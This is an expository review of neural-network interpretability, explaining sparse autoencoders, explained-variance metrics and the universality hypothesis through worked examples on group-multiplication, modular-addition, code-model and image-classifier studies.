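# Universal features across neural networks and the activation variance that feature dictionaries leave unexplained

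## Features, feature dictionaries and explained variance

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers it receives from the layer before. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are the constants in that arithmetic, until the outputs are good. Nobody chooses the intermediate numbers, so interpretability researchers try to work out what they represent. These researchers often assume that the numbers encode features, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in French". The universality hypothesis is that separately trained networks learn the same features. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool for listing a network's features, reproduce the intermediate numbers only in part, and researchers disagree about what the remainder contains.

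### Activations, neurons and features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, the model computes a vector of numbers for each token position, called the *activation*. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, activations often come from the residual stream, a running sum that passes through the whole network. Each layer takes this sum as input and adds its own output to it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this output stays in the sum until a later layer adds something that cancels it. Researchers also study the outputs of the two parts of a layer: the attention block, which moves information between positions, and the multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately.

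A neuron is a single entry of an activation inside an MLP. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) reports that one neuron in a very small language model responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

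The usual way around this is to look for directions instead of neurons. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents internally, and the common assumption is that each feature has its own direction in activation space, the space with one axis per entry of the activation. Such a direction can involve many neurons at once. The linear representation hypothesis puts the assumption into a formula:

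x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, each d is a direction that is the same for every input, and each f is the strength of one property for the current input.

Bricken and colleagues cite a long record of meaningful directions in support, along with an apparent counterexample that was resolved when another researcher described the features differently. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, list counterexamples that have held up better: circular representations with more than one dimension in the Mistral and Llama language models, and "onion-like" features in small recurrent networks that do not fit in any linear subspace. They also mention a weaker hypothesis, that only some features are linear. If the weaker hypothesis is true, a method built on the formula will miss part of the activation however well it works.

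### Superposition

A space with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more than n features by letting their directions overlap. This overlap causes interference, which means that a measurement along one feature's direction also picks up traces of the others. The interference stays small when features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are present on any one input.

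Shi and colleagues work through a case with three features in two dimensions, where the features' directions are 120° apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, a reading along its direction gives 1, and a reading along either of the others gives −½, the cosine of 120°. ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes these false readings and makes the recovery exact. If two features are present at strength 1, the reading for each of them drops to ½. If all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no features.

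In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into a narrower layer and reconstruct it with a ReLU. The networks learned overlapping arrangements of features, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra, and whether a feature was in superposition changed abruptly, as in a phase change. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

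Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they may seem, because they can arise without it. If two orthogonal feature directions are rotated 45° away from the neuron axes, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions stay orthogonal and rotating them back separates the features without loss. Bricken and colleagues describe another case, in which a single on/off neuron serves four mutually exclusive features that each call for a different next token. The average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8, if the neuron fires on only one feature, and ln 2, about 0.7, if it fires on two. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron.

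### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, it should be possible to infer those directions from many activations. Solving this problem exactly is computationally intractable. Bricken and colleagues chose an approximate method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because it scales to very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot read. An SAE has much the same structure as an MLP layer, so the two should be similarly able to recover features.

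A sparse autoencoder is a small network with two steps. The encoder takes an activation x and computes a strength for every entry in a large learned set:

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

The decoder rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = Dz + b

W and D are learned weight matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. The columns of D are the directions, which together make up the *dictionary*. A *latent* is one entry of the dictionary, with its direction and its strength z. The *reconstruction error* is x − x̂.

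In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term favors accurate reconstruction. The second, the L1 penalty, grows in proportion to the latents' total strength and so pushes most latents to zero, with λ setting the penalty's weight. The directions must have length one, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, reached 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4.

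The standard measure of sparsity is *L0*, the average number of latents active on one activation. The L1 penalty controls L0 only indirectly, and it also penalizes large strengths, which biases them downward. This bias is called shrinkage. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates it with a single latent whose correct strength is 1. If the latent's strength is z and λ = 1, the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = ½, so the autoencoder learns the right direction but gives the latent half its correct strength.

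Later variants separate the choice of active latents from the measurement of their strengths. The gated autoencoder uses two linked encoders for this. TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the k largest values from the encoder and sets the rest to zero, so L0 equals k and the loss needs no sparsity penalty. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets the rest to zero. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on the number of active latents. Because that number changes only in jumps, it has no useful gradient, so they estimate the gradient of the average loss over many activations instead. At equal sparsity on Google's Gemma 2 9B model, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK and more faithfully than the gated autoencoder.

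A small example shows how the rules differ. A dictionary has four latents in three dimensions, both offsets are zero, and the encoder measures how far the activation x = (2, 1, 1) extends along each latent's direction.

| Latent | Direction | Encoder value | TopK with k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | (−0.6, 0.8, 0) | −0.4 | 0 |

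The reconstruction is 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 1.4 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2, 0.84, 1.12). The reconstruction error is (0, 0.16, −0.12), and its squared length is 0.0256 + 0.0144 = 0.04. JumpReLU with all thresholds at 0.5 gives the same result. Plain ReLU would also keep latent 3, which here would make the reconstruction perfect but require a third active latent. Lowering every encoder value by 0.2 would turn off latent 3 under plain ReLU, but it would also reduce the strengths of the other two latents to 1.8 and 1.2 and raise the squared error from 0.04 to 0.12.

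Some latents in a trained dictionary never activate. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents never activated when they took no steps to prevent this, compared with 7% in their largest autoencoder when they did. The size of a dictionary is therefore an upper limit on the number of latents in use.

Many papers call the latents themselves features, and *Position* (2025), which argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, treats "feature", "activation", "neuron" and "dimension" as interchangeable. The difference between latents and features matters because a latent is a product of the autoencoder's training and may not correspond to a feature that the network uses.

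### Explained variance

The usual score for a dictionary's accuracy is the *fraction of variance unexplained* (FVU). It divides the average squared reconstruction error by the variance of the activations:

FVU = mean of |x − x̂|² ÷ mean of |x − x̄|²

where x̄ is the average activation. A perfect dictionary scores 0. One that always returned the average activation, and so carried no information about the input, would score 1. The explained fraction is one minus the FVU.

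We can compute the FVU for a small dataset by adding a second activation, (4, 1, 1), to the example above. TopK again keeps latents 1 and 2, now with strengths 4.0 and 1.4. The error is the same as before, (0, 0.16, −0.12), so the mean squared error is 0.04. The average activation is (3, 1, 1), and both activations lie at distance 1 from it, so the variance is 1. The FVU is therefore 0.04 / 1 = 0.04, and the dictionary explains 96% of the variance.

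If the denominator uses zero in place of the average activation, it becomes the mean squared length of the two activations. Their squared lengths are 6 and 18, so the mean is 12, and 0.04 ÷ 12 is about 0.003. The same dictionary now scores 99.7% on the same data. The score rises because these activations are far from the origin and close to each other, and with a baseline of zero, reproducing what they have in common counts toward the score.

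*Jumping Ahead* and the study by Gao and colleagues both use the mean as the baseline, but Gao and colleagues first subtract from each activation the average of its own entries and rescale it to length one. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines explained variance using the variance of the error instead of its size, so it ignores any error that is the same on every input. In the example the error is constant, so by this definition the dictionary explains 100%. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) computes the fraction token by token and then aggregates. The result also depends on which tokens are included. Engels and colleagues left out the first 200 positions of each text because autoencoders reconstruct early tokens more easily. Published percentages are comparable only when all these choices match, which is often not the case.

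Even the standard formula can overstate how well a dictionary performs. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten language models in which a few extremely large entries, at a few positions, put 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. Autoencoders reproduce that direction almost perfectly. On Qwen-2.5-7B, their dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. The two-activation example has the same problem, since all its variance lies along the first axis and all its error lies elsewhere.

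A good FVU also does not show that the latents match the true features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Dictionaries with 3,200 latents explained about 67% of the variance, but only 3 of the true directions had a close counterpart among the latents. The directions were random, without the correlations that real features presumably have, so the gap between variance explained and features recovered could well be smaller in a language model.

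A second score, *loss recovered*, measures how well the reconstructions preserve the model's predictions. To compute it, researchers divide the rise in prediction loss when reconstructions replace the activations by the rise when zeros replace them, then subtract the ratio from one. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one no better than zeros scores 0%. Some researchers use the mean activation instead of zeros, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

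Bricken and colleagues left open whether networks are in some fundamental sense made of features, or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. One way to find out is to check whether different networks have the same features, a hypothesis that interpretability researchers proposed in 2020 and called universality. A separate question is how much of a network the known features cover. What they leave out is often called dark matter, which can mean either features that no dictionary has found or activation variance that no dictionary explains.

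## What it means for two networks to learn the same feature

The universality hypothesis took its present form in *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay about image classifiers that makes three claims and calls them speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions in activation space. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which are small parts of a network whose computation a person can follow. The third, called universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks.

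Whether different networks learn the same features affects how interpretability researchers should spend their time. Olah and colleagues wrote that if universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile a "periodic table of visual features" and reuse it for each new model. If it mostly failed, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that those models stopped changing every year. There could also be cases in between, where only some lessons transfer.

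"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reported that a few simple features, such as curve detectors, turned up in several image classifiers with different designs. It called this evidence anecdotal and said a proper test would characterize several features, show that those same features form in many models, and then show that the same weights connect them. Few studies have attempted the whole test. Most have covered one part, and the results can differ from part to part.

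### Four meanings of "the same"

Researchers now use the word universality for at least four claims:

- **Units.** A neuron in one network has a counterpart neuron in the other. Studies of neurons that recur across training runs of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, test this claim.
- **Directions.** The features match as directions, so a linear map turns one network's activations into the other's.
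- **Geometry.** The networks agree on which inputs are similar to each other. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which predicts that models converge on a shared representation of reality as they grow, is a claim of this kind.
- **Algorithms.** The networks get from input to output by the same steps.

A pair of very small networks shows how these claims come apart. Both networks represent two independent features of equal variance, with strengths s and t, and both have two neurons. Network A gives each feature its own neuron. Network B stores the same features rotated by 45°, as in the earlier example of polysemantic neurons without superposition:

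A: neuron 1 = s, neuron 2 = t

B: neuron 1 = (s + t)/√2, neuron 2 = (t − s)/√2

Only half the variance of B's first neuron comes from s, so its correlation with A's first neuron is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Every other pairing has a correlation of the same size, though one is negative. The two planes are identical, and rotating B's activations back by 45° recovers s and t exactly, but someone who compared the networks neuron by neuron would find no close match in B for any neuron in A.

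| Claim | Basis of comparison | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Single neurons | Best correlation about 0.71 |
| Directions | Activations after the best linear map | Exact match |
| Geometry | Distances between inputs | Exact match, since rotation preserves distance |
| Algorithms | Steps from input to output | Unknown, since these activations do not settle it |

The claims in the table don't run from strictest to loosest, because two networks can match in their units and still differ in their geometry. Suppose a network C has one neuron equal to s and another equal to 3t. Its neurons correlate perfectly with A's, so the claim about units holds. But in A, an input with only the first feature and an input with only the second are equally far from an input with neither, while in C one is three times as far away as the other.

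An exact linear map also doesn't determine which directions are the features. It shows that A and B hold the same information in the same plane, but any two independent directions in that plane would pass the test equally well. A researcher needs another reason to single out s and t, such as their sparsity or how later layers use them.

Correlation can also be high between detectors of importantly different features. Olah and colleagues worried about this for pairs such as a fur-texture detector and a dog-body detector. Suppose that 10% of images show a dog, that all of these show fur, and that another 2% show fur without a dog. Perfect detectors of dogs and of fur would then correlate at 0.90, well above the 0.71 between neurons in A and B, even though A and B store exactly the same two features.

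### The argument for universality

The case for universality has three premises, each of which faces a serious objection: the data and the task make certain features useful, training finds those features, and our tools reveal them. If all three are true, a researcher should get similar lists of features from two networks with similar training.

Data and task may favor some features over others. Olah and colleagues point out that the first layer of an image model reliably learns Gabor filters, which detect stripes and edges at particular angles, and they ask why later layers should be any different. But a task can have many equally good solutions. In addition modulo 59, numbers wrap around after 58 as a clock wraps around after 12. If a + b = c, then 5a + 5b = 5c, and multiplying by 5 only shuffles the 59 numbers. The full addition table therefore looks the same after the shuffle, so nothing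 in it can favor a feature over the shuffled version of that feature. Which one a network learns must depend on something else, such as the random starting weights.

Training might also fail to find whatever features are best. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) describes neural networks as nonconvex, meaning that the loss can have many separate low points, and overparameterized, meaning that a network has more weights than it needs to fit its data. Two training runs can therefore end in different places with equally good results. Simon and colleagues still count representations that recur across models among their evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging, and they say that such regularities have become more common as the field has converged on best practices. However, models that people build and train in similar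 ways may resemble each other for that reason alone.

The premise about tools is the hardest to check. Comparing features requires a list of features from each network, and the method that produces the lists may hide a match, as neuron correlations do for A and B. A method with strong assumptions may also create a false match by returning similar lists for dissimilar networks. Sparse autoencoders add another difficulty, since two dictionaries trained on the same activations can differ even when only the seed changes.

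Small networks that learn arithmetic are useful for examining these premises because researchers can work out the possible features in advance from the mathematics of the task, and the networks are small enough to analyze completely.

### Networks that learn group operations

A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. One example is S₅, the 120 ways to reorder five objects, where combining two elements means doing one reordering after the other. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to take two elements a and b of a group and output their combination ab.

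Their solution relies on representations in the mathematical sense. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. Every finite group has a finite list of basic representations, called irreducible, from which all others can be built. S₅ has six of them besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything. The simplest of the six, called sign, assigns 1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Two others use 4 × 4 matrices, two use 5 × 5 matrices and one uses 6 × 6 matrices.

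According to Chughtai and colleagues, the networks work in three steps:

1. The embedding, which is the layer that turns each input into a vector, looks up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate answer c, the output layer multiplies ρ(ab) by the matrix for the inverse of c and adds up the diagonal entries of the result. The total is largest when the result is the identity matrix, and this happens when c = ab.

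With the sign representation, two odd reorderings give (−1) × (−1) = 1, so the even candidates score 1 and the odd ones score −1. This rules out 60 of the 120 candidates but leaves the other 60 tied. Either of the 4 × 4 representations is enough on its own to identify the answer, because it assigns a different matrix to every element.

Detailed evidence supports this account. In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly enough for the single entry of the sign representation and the 16 entries of the 4 × 4 standard representation. Deleting the part of the hidden layer that held ρ(ab) for the standard representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, compared with about 4.8 for guessing evenly among the 120 answers. Deleting the parts that their account treats as irrelevant did not hurt performance.

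They then looked for the same algorithm in networks trained on seven groups, using two architectures and four seeds for each, and found it every time. The networks differed in which representations they learned and how many. Across 50 seeds on S₅, the sign and standard representations were the most common. The other 4 × 4 representation and the two 5 × 5 representations appeared less often, and the 6 × 6 one never appeared. Transformers learned fewer representations than plain multilayer perceptrons, despite having more parameters.

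Chughtai and colleagues distinguish strong universality, in which similar training always produces the same features and circuits, from weak universality, in which networks follow common principles but differ in the details. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one. Olah and colleagues had imagined a periodic table of features. A weaker version might still be possible, in which the list of possible features is fixed but each network learns only some of them.

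These results are also evidence against a simple version of the premise about training. The networks learned the standard representation more often, even though the less common 4 × 4 representation would have given better performance for the same total size of weights. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to favor simpler representations, meaning those with smaller matrices, but found only a loose tendency in that direction.

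#### A second description of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on S₅ and reached a different conclusion about how it works. Almost every neuron received only a few distinct input values, and each value corresponded to one coset. A subgroup divides the group into blocks of equal size, called cosets. For example, the reorderings that send object 5 to place 1 form one coset, those that send it to place 2 form another, and so on.

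A neuron can use these blocks to test a single fact about the answer. Suppose that the combination ab means "first b, then a". It sends 5 to 1 exactly when b sends 5 to some place i and a sends that same i to 1. The neuron receives one number from each input, depending on i:

| Place i | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from a, if a sends i to 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Number from b, if b sends 5 to i | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

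If b sends 5 to 2 and a sends 2 to 1, the numbers are −2 and 2, which cancel. If a sends 4 to 1 instead, the numbers are −2 and −2. Their sum is −4, which ReLU turns into zero, so the neuron gives the same output in both cases. A partner neuron with all signs reversed outputs 4 in the second case, so it distinguishes the two. Both neurons output zero only when ab sends 5 to 1. Twenty-five tests of this kind, one for each object and place, are enough to identify any reordering of five objects.

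Stander and colleagues took their disagreement with Chughtai and colleagues as a warning that it is very hard to be confident in an interpretation, even of a small network on a well-understood task. The disagreement bears on the premise that our tools reveal a network's features, since two careful teams studied the same setting and listed different features.

Researchers can describe the same weights in terms of either cosets or the standard representation, because any quantity that depends only on where a reordering sends 5, and whose values add up to zero as they do in each row of the table, is a weighted sum of entries in the standard representation's matrices. The accounts still differ over whether the hidden layer multiplies matrices or checks for cancellation. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, credit later work by Wu and colleagues with reconciling the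 two accounts.

Jeong and colleagues also tested how far the task alone determines what a network learns. Before any training, they used a group's multiplication table to work out which subspace the embeddings should end up in. Relabeling the elements in certain ways leaves the task unchanged, and a subspace that respects this symmetry must consist of complete irreducible representations. To solve the task, the subspace must also distinguish all the elements from one another. On S₅, the smallest subspaces that meet both conditions have 16 dimensions, and there are exactly two, which fits the two 4 × 4 representations.

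The symmetry is a property of the task and does not constrain gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, so Jeong and colleagues had to check separately that training leads to the subspaces the symmetry predicts. When they confined the embeddings to one of these subspaces, the median number of steps to reach 95% accuracy on unseen pairs fell from 64,050 to 150. In runs without intervention, the embeddings moved toward the predicted subspace long before accuracy on unseen pairs rose. Choosing different training examples changed the time this took by tens of thousands of steps but did not change where the embeddings ended up.

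This is good evidence that the task can determine a network's features up to a short list of alternatives. But networks don't always learn the smallest solution. Some of the 50 networks in the earlier study learned 5 × 5 representations, which the symmetry permits, even though a smaller subspace without them is sufficient for the task.

### The clock and the pizza

Addition modulo a fixed number is also a group operation, but a simpler one. Its irreducible representations are rotations, so the algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues amounts to placing each number on a circle and adding angles. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found this method in a small transformer. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named it the clock algorithm and argued that some networks use a different one.

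Both algorithms start by placing the numbers evenly around a circle. With 12 numbers, as on a clock, the number t sits at an angle of 30° × t. To compute 10 + 3, the clock algorithm adds 300° and 90°, which makes 390°. This is the same angle as 30°, so the answer is 1.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. For 10 and 3 this is roughly (0.25, 0.07), which lies at an angle of 15°. The midpoints of all pairs that sum to 1 lie on one line through the center at that angle, and each other answer has its own line. The points nearest to a given line form two opposite slices of the disc, which gives the algorithm its name. The pair 6 and 7 also sums to 1, but its midpoint is on the opposite side of the center from that of 10 and 3. The network therefore has to treat opposite sides alike, which requires something like an absolute value.

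| Sum modulo 12 | Clock: total angle | Pizza: midpoint | Distance of midpoint from center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 390°, same as 30° | (−0.93, −0.25) | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 390°, same as 30° | (0.25, 0.07) | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 = 8 | 240° | (0, 0) | 0 |

The last row shows the pizza algorithm's weakness. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle have their midpoint at the center, where all the lines cross. The pairs 1 and 7, and 2 and 8, have different sums but share this midpoint, so the network cannot determine the right answer from it.

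The same weakness appears in the formulas for the logits, which are the scores that a network gives to candidate answers. For a candidate c, the two algorithms give

clock: cos(30° × (a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(15° × (a − b))| × cos(30° × (a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the center. For 10 + 3, the clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 and its neighbors 0.87. The pizza gives 0.26 and 0.22, so the correct answer still scores highest, but by a much smaller margin. A pizza network's confidence should therefore depend on the difference a − b, while a clock network's should not.

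Zhong and colleagues checked this in networks trained on addition modulo 59. These networks use several circles, each with its own frequency, which is the number of times that counting from 0 to 58 goes around the circle. Model A's attention was fixed to mix the two inputs the same way every time, while Model B had ordinary, learned attention. When they reduced Model A to a single circle, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

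They also defined a score called distance irrelevance, which is low when the logit of the correct answer depends strongly on a − b. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B scored 0.85. In Model A, one circle alone gave only 32.8% accuracy, while three circles together gave 91.4%, because a pair that is opposite on one circle is usually not opposite on the others.

Zhong and colleagues attribute the difference to the operations available to each network. The clock algorithm requires multiplying values from the two inputs, which learned attention can do, while the pizza algorithm requires only an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLUs. When they varied attention strength and network width, models switched sharply from one algorithm to the other. Some models ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used arrangements that were not circles. Models A and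 B both represent numbers as points on circles, so on this account they share a representation but use different algorithms.

#### The reply

Two later papers with overlapping authors dispute that the algorithms differ. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) describe both kinds of network as running an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, for example, a number below 12 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. In a pizza network, one group of neurons had a frequency of 15. Since 59/15 is about 3.9, a neuron in this group that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Each group narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates, and groups with different spacings together single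 out one. McCracken and colleagues found the same pattern in a clock network.

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, made the argument more exact. They model the input to each first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, as

cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers on one of the circles, and φ and ψ are constants called phases that belong to the neuron. If the two phases are equal, a standard identity turns this into

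(cos θₐ + cos θ_b) cos φ − (sin θₐ + sin θ_b) sin φ

The neuron then depends on the inputs only through the sum of their two positions on the circle, which is twice the pizza's midpoint. Together, the neurons for that circle trace out a disc. If the phases differ, the neurons depend on all four of the numbers cos θₐ, sin θₐ, cos θ_b and sin θ_b, and they trace out a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding the four coordinates in pairs projects the torus linearly onto the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that all of these networks use one class of manifolds (smooth shapes such as a disc or a torus).

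The proof that the clock representation cannot occur in the first layer requires that the neurons have the simple form above, that each neuron's two phases have the same probability distribution, and that the phases vary continuously instead of taking only a few values. The analysis also assumes that both inputs share one embedding.

The tests mostly support the conditions. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined one circle in each of the pizza and clock models that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance of the first-layer inputs, as a disc requires. A network that received its two embeddings side by side needed four dimensions, as a torus requires, with about a quarter of the variance in each. Across 703 trained networks, the phases had very similar distributions in models with fixed attention and models with learned attention.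 However, the method for estimating the phases assumed that the neurons have the simple form, so this comparison cannot confirm that they do.

The reply makes a strong case that the clock model's first layer contains a pizza disc, which nobody had reported before. Its case that the algorithms are the same is weaker, because the two published models still differ in how strongly their outputs depend on a − b, and a common shape in the first layer does not explain that difference. Counting a torus and its projection as the same class is also a generous standard. If the inputs are 3 and 10, a point on the torus shows which came first. The disc loses this order, although the order does not matter for addition.

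The comparison also ignores which frequencies each network learned. Before comparing neurons, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues relabel the numbers so that every circle has the same frequency, using the same kind of shuffle as multiplication by 5. This is reasonable for testing whether networks share a method, but a researcher who wanted to reuse one network's list of features in another would still have to find out which frequencies the second network had learned. In this respect the modular-addition results agree with those on S₅, where networks share a family of solutions but differ in which members they use.

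### Shared content in two code models

There is no mathematical list of possible features for larger models, but a programming language's grammar fixes its list of constructs, which can serve as a partial substitute. In *What, Where, and How* (July 2026), Wilam used this approach to compare two language models for code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B, on 58 constructs in Python and 57 in Rust.

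For each construct, such as a for loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it and 50 that contained only its keyword, for instance inside a comment. Wilam counted an entry of an MLP's output as active if its size exceeded 0.5, then took the entries that were active on every prompt using the construct and calculated the fraction that were not active for the keyword alone. This concept fraction measures how much of the response is specific to the construct rather than the word.

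Constructs with high concept fractions in one model tended to have high concept fractions in the other. The rank correlation was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But concept fractions peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and at layers 6 and 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. Within each model, the peak layers were nearly the same for both languages. For six simple Python keywords, including import and break, the number of active entries jumped at layers 2 and 3 in Qwen, while in DeepSeek it stayed near zero until layers 10 to 12 and then rose smoothly. Wilam concludes that universality holds for the content of representations but not for the organization of the computation.

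Shared content means something fairly weak here, because two models can rank constructs in the same order without using matching neurons or directions for any of them. Wilam also reports that a construct's concept fraction depends heavily on how ambiguous its keyword is, which is a property of the programming language that any competent model would encounter. Some content was not shared. In Qwen, nine Rust type-system keywords activated sets of entries with an average overlap of 0.54, compared with 0.11 for random groups of keywords, but DeepSeek showed no such cluster.

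The differences in placement also depend on the method. Wilam applied one threshold to both models and all layers, although the typical size of activations can vary between models and layers. At a threshold of 0.1, concept fractions were close to zero. DeepSeek's peak at layers 6 and 7 also comes before the layers where the six simple keywords have many active entries, so it may be based on small counts. To test whether the entries mattered to the model's predictions, Wilam set them to zero, but only in Qwen and only for Python. Of the seven constructs with reported results, four clearly passed, two were marginal and one failed.

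Qwen and DeepSeek differ in architecture, training data and starting weights, so the study cannot show which of these moved the peak from layer 18 to layer 6. It also includes only one training run of each model, so it is unknown how much two copies of Qwen with different seeds would differ. Wilam predicts from the pattern that a third model with an early peak should also have a smooth build-up and share more neurons between programming languages.

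## Neurons that recur in separately trained networks

Several groups have trained one network design repeatedly on the same data, varying only the random seed, and then searched the resulting networks for matching neurons. This directly tests the claim that individual neurons recur across networks.

### Comparing neurons by correlation

To compare two neurons, researchers run both networks on the same inputs and correlate the neurons' outputs. The correlation is 1 if the outputs always rise and fall in proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. For two on/off neurons that are rarely active, and equally often, the correlation is roughly the fraction of tokens activating one that also activate the other. For example, if each is active on 1% of tokens and half of those tokens activate both, their correlation is (0.005 − 0.0001) ÷ 0.0099, or about 0.5.

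The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so researchers compare a neuron with every candidate in the other network and keep the highest correlation. This value can be high even if the two networks' neurons lie along unrelated directions. In the earlier example of a 45° rotation it was 0.71, the lowest value any rotation in a plane can give if we ignore signs. Real layers have far more dimensions, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Researchers therefore need a baseline, such as the highest correlation they get after replacing the second network's neurons with random mixtures of themselves.

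### Image classifiers

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four copies of a network based on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The copies started from different weights and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Each of the first five layers slides a set of small pattern detectors across the image, and Li and colleagues treated each detector as one unit. They paired the units of two copies in two ways. One-to-one matching gives every unit its own partner and maximizes the total correlation. Many-to-one matching gives each unit its most similar counterpart, so several units can share a partner.

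In the first layer, both methods chose the same partner for most units, and the best pairs had correlations near 1. Where the methods disagreed, one-to-one matching was often much worse. Li and colleagues suggest that one network may use six units for a group of patterns that another covers with five, which leaves the sixth without a good partner. But some units had no close counterpart under either method, and their share was larger in the later layers:

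| Layer | Units | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

A unit without a partner might still correspond to a small group of units in the other network. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a linear map to predict each unit in one network from the units in another, with an L1 penalty that pushed most of the map's weights to zero. In the second layer, a map that used an average of 2.5 units per prediction had an error of 0.392, compared with 0.372 for a map without the penalty. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but divide them among units differently.

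In layers 3 to 5, even the map trained without a penalty had errors of 0.43 to 0.48. A map that predicts nothing appears to have an error of about 0.5. Some of this error may come from the map itself. A mild penalty lowered the error in layer 4 from 0.478 to 0.423, which suggests that training without one had not found the best map.

Li and colleagues did not compare their correlations with a baseline. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) later used pairs of untrained networks as a baseline in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*. After one-to-one matching of neurons, two trained image classifiers had a lower average correlation than two untrained networks at all but the narrowest widths. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed the trained pair's average correlation. This is strong evidence that training does not generally lead to the same neurons,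 although an average over all layers could hide a minority of close matches.

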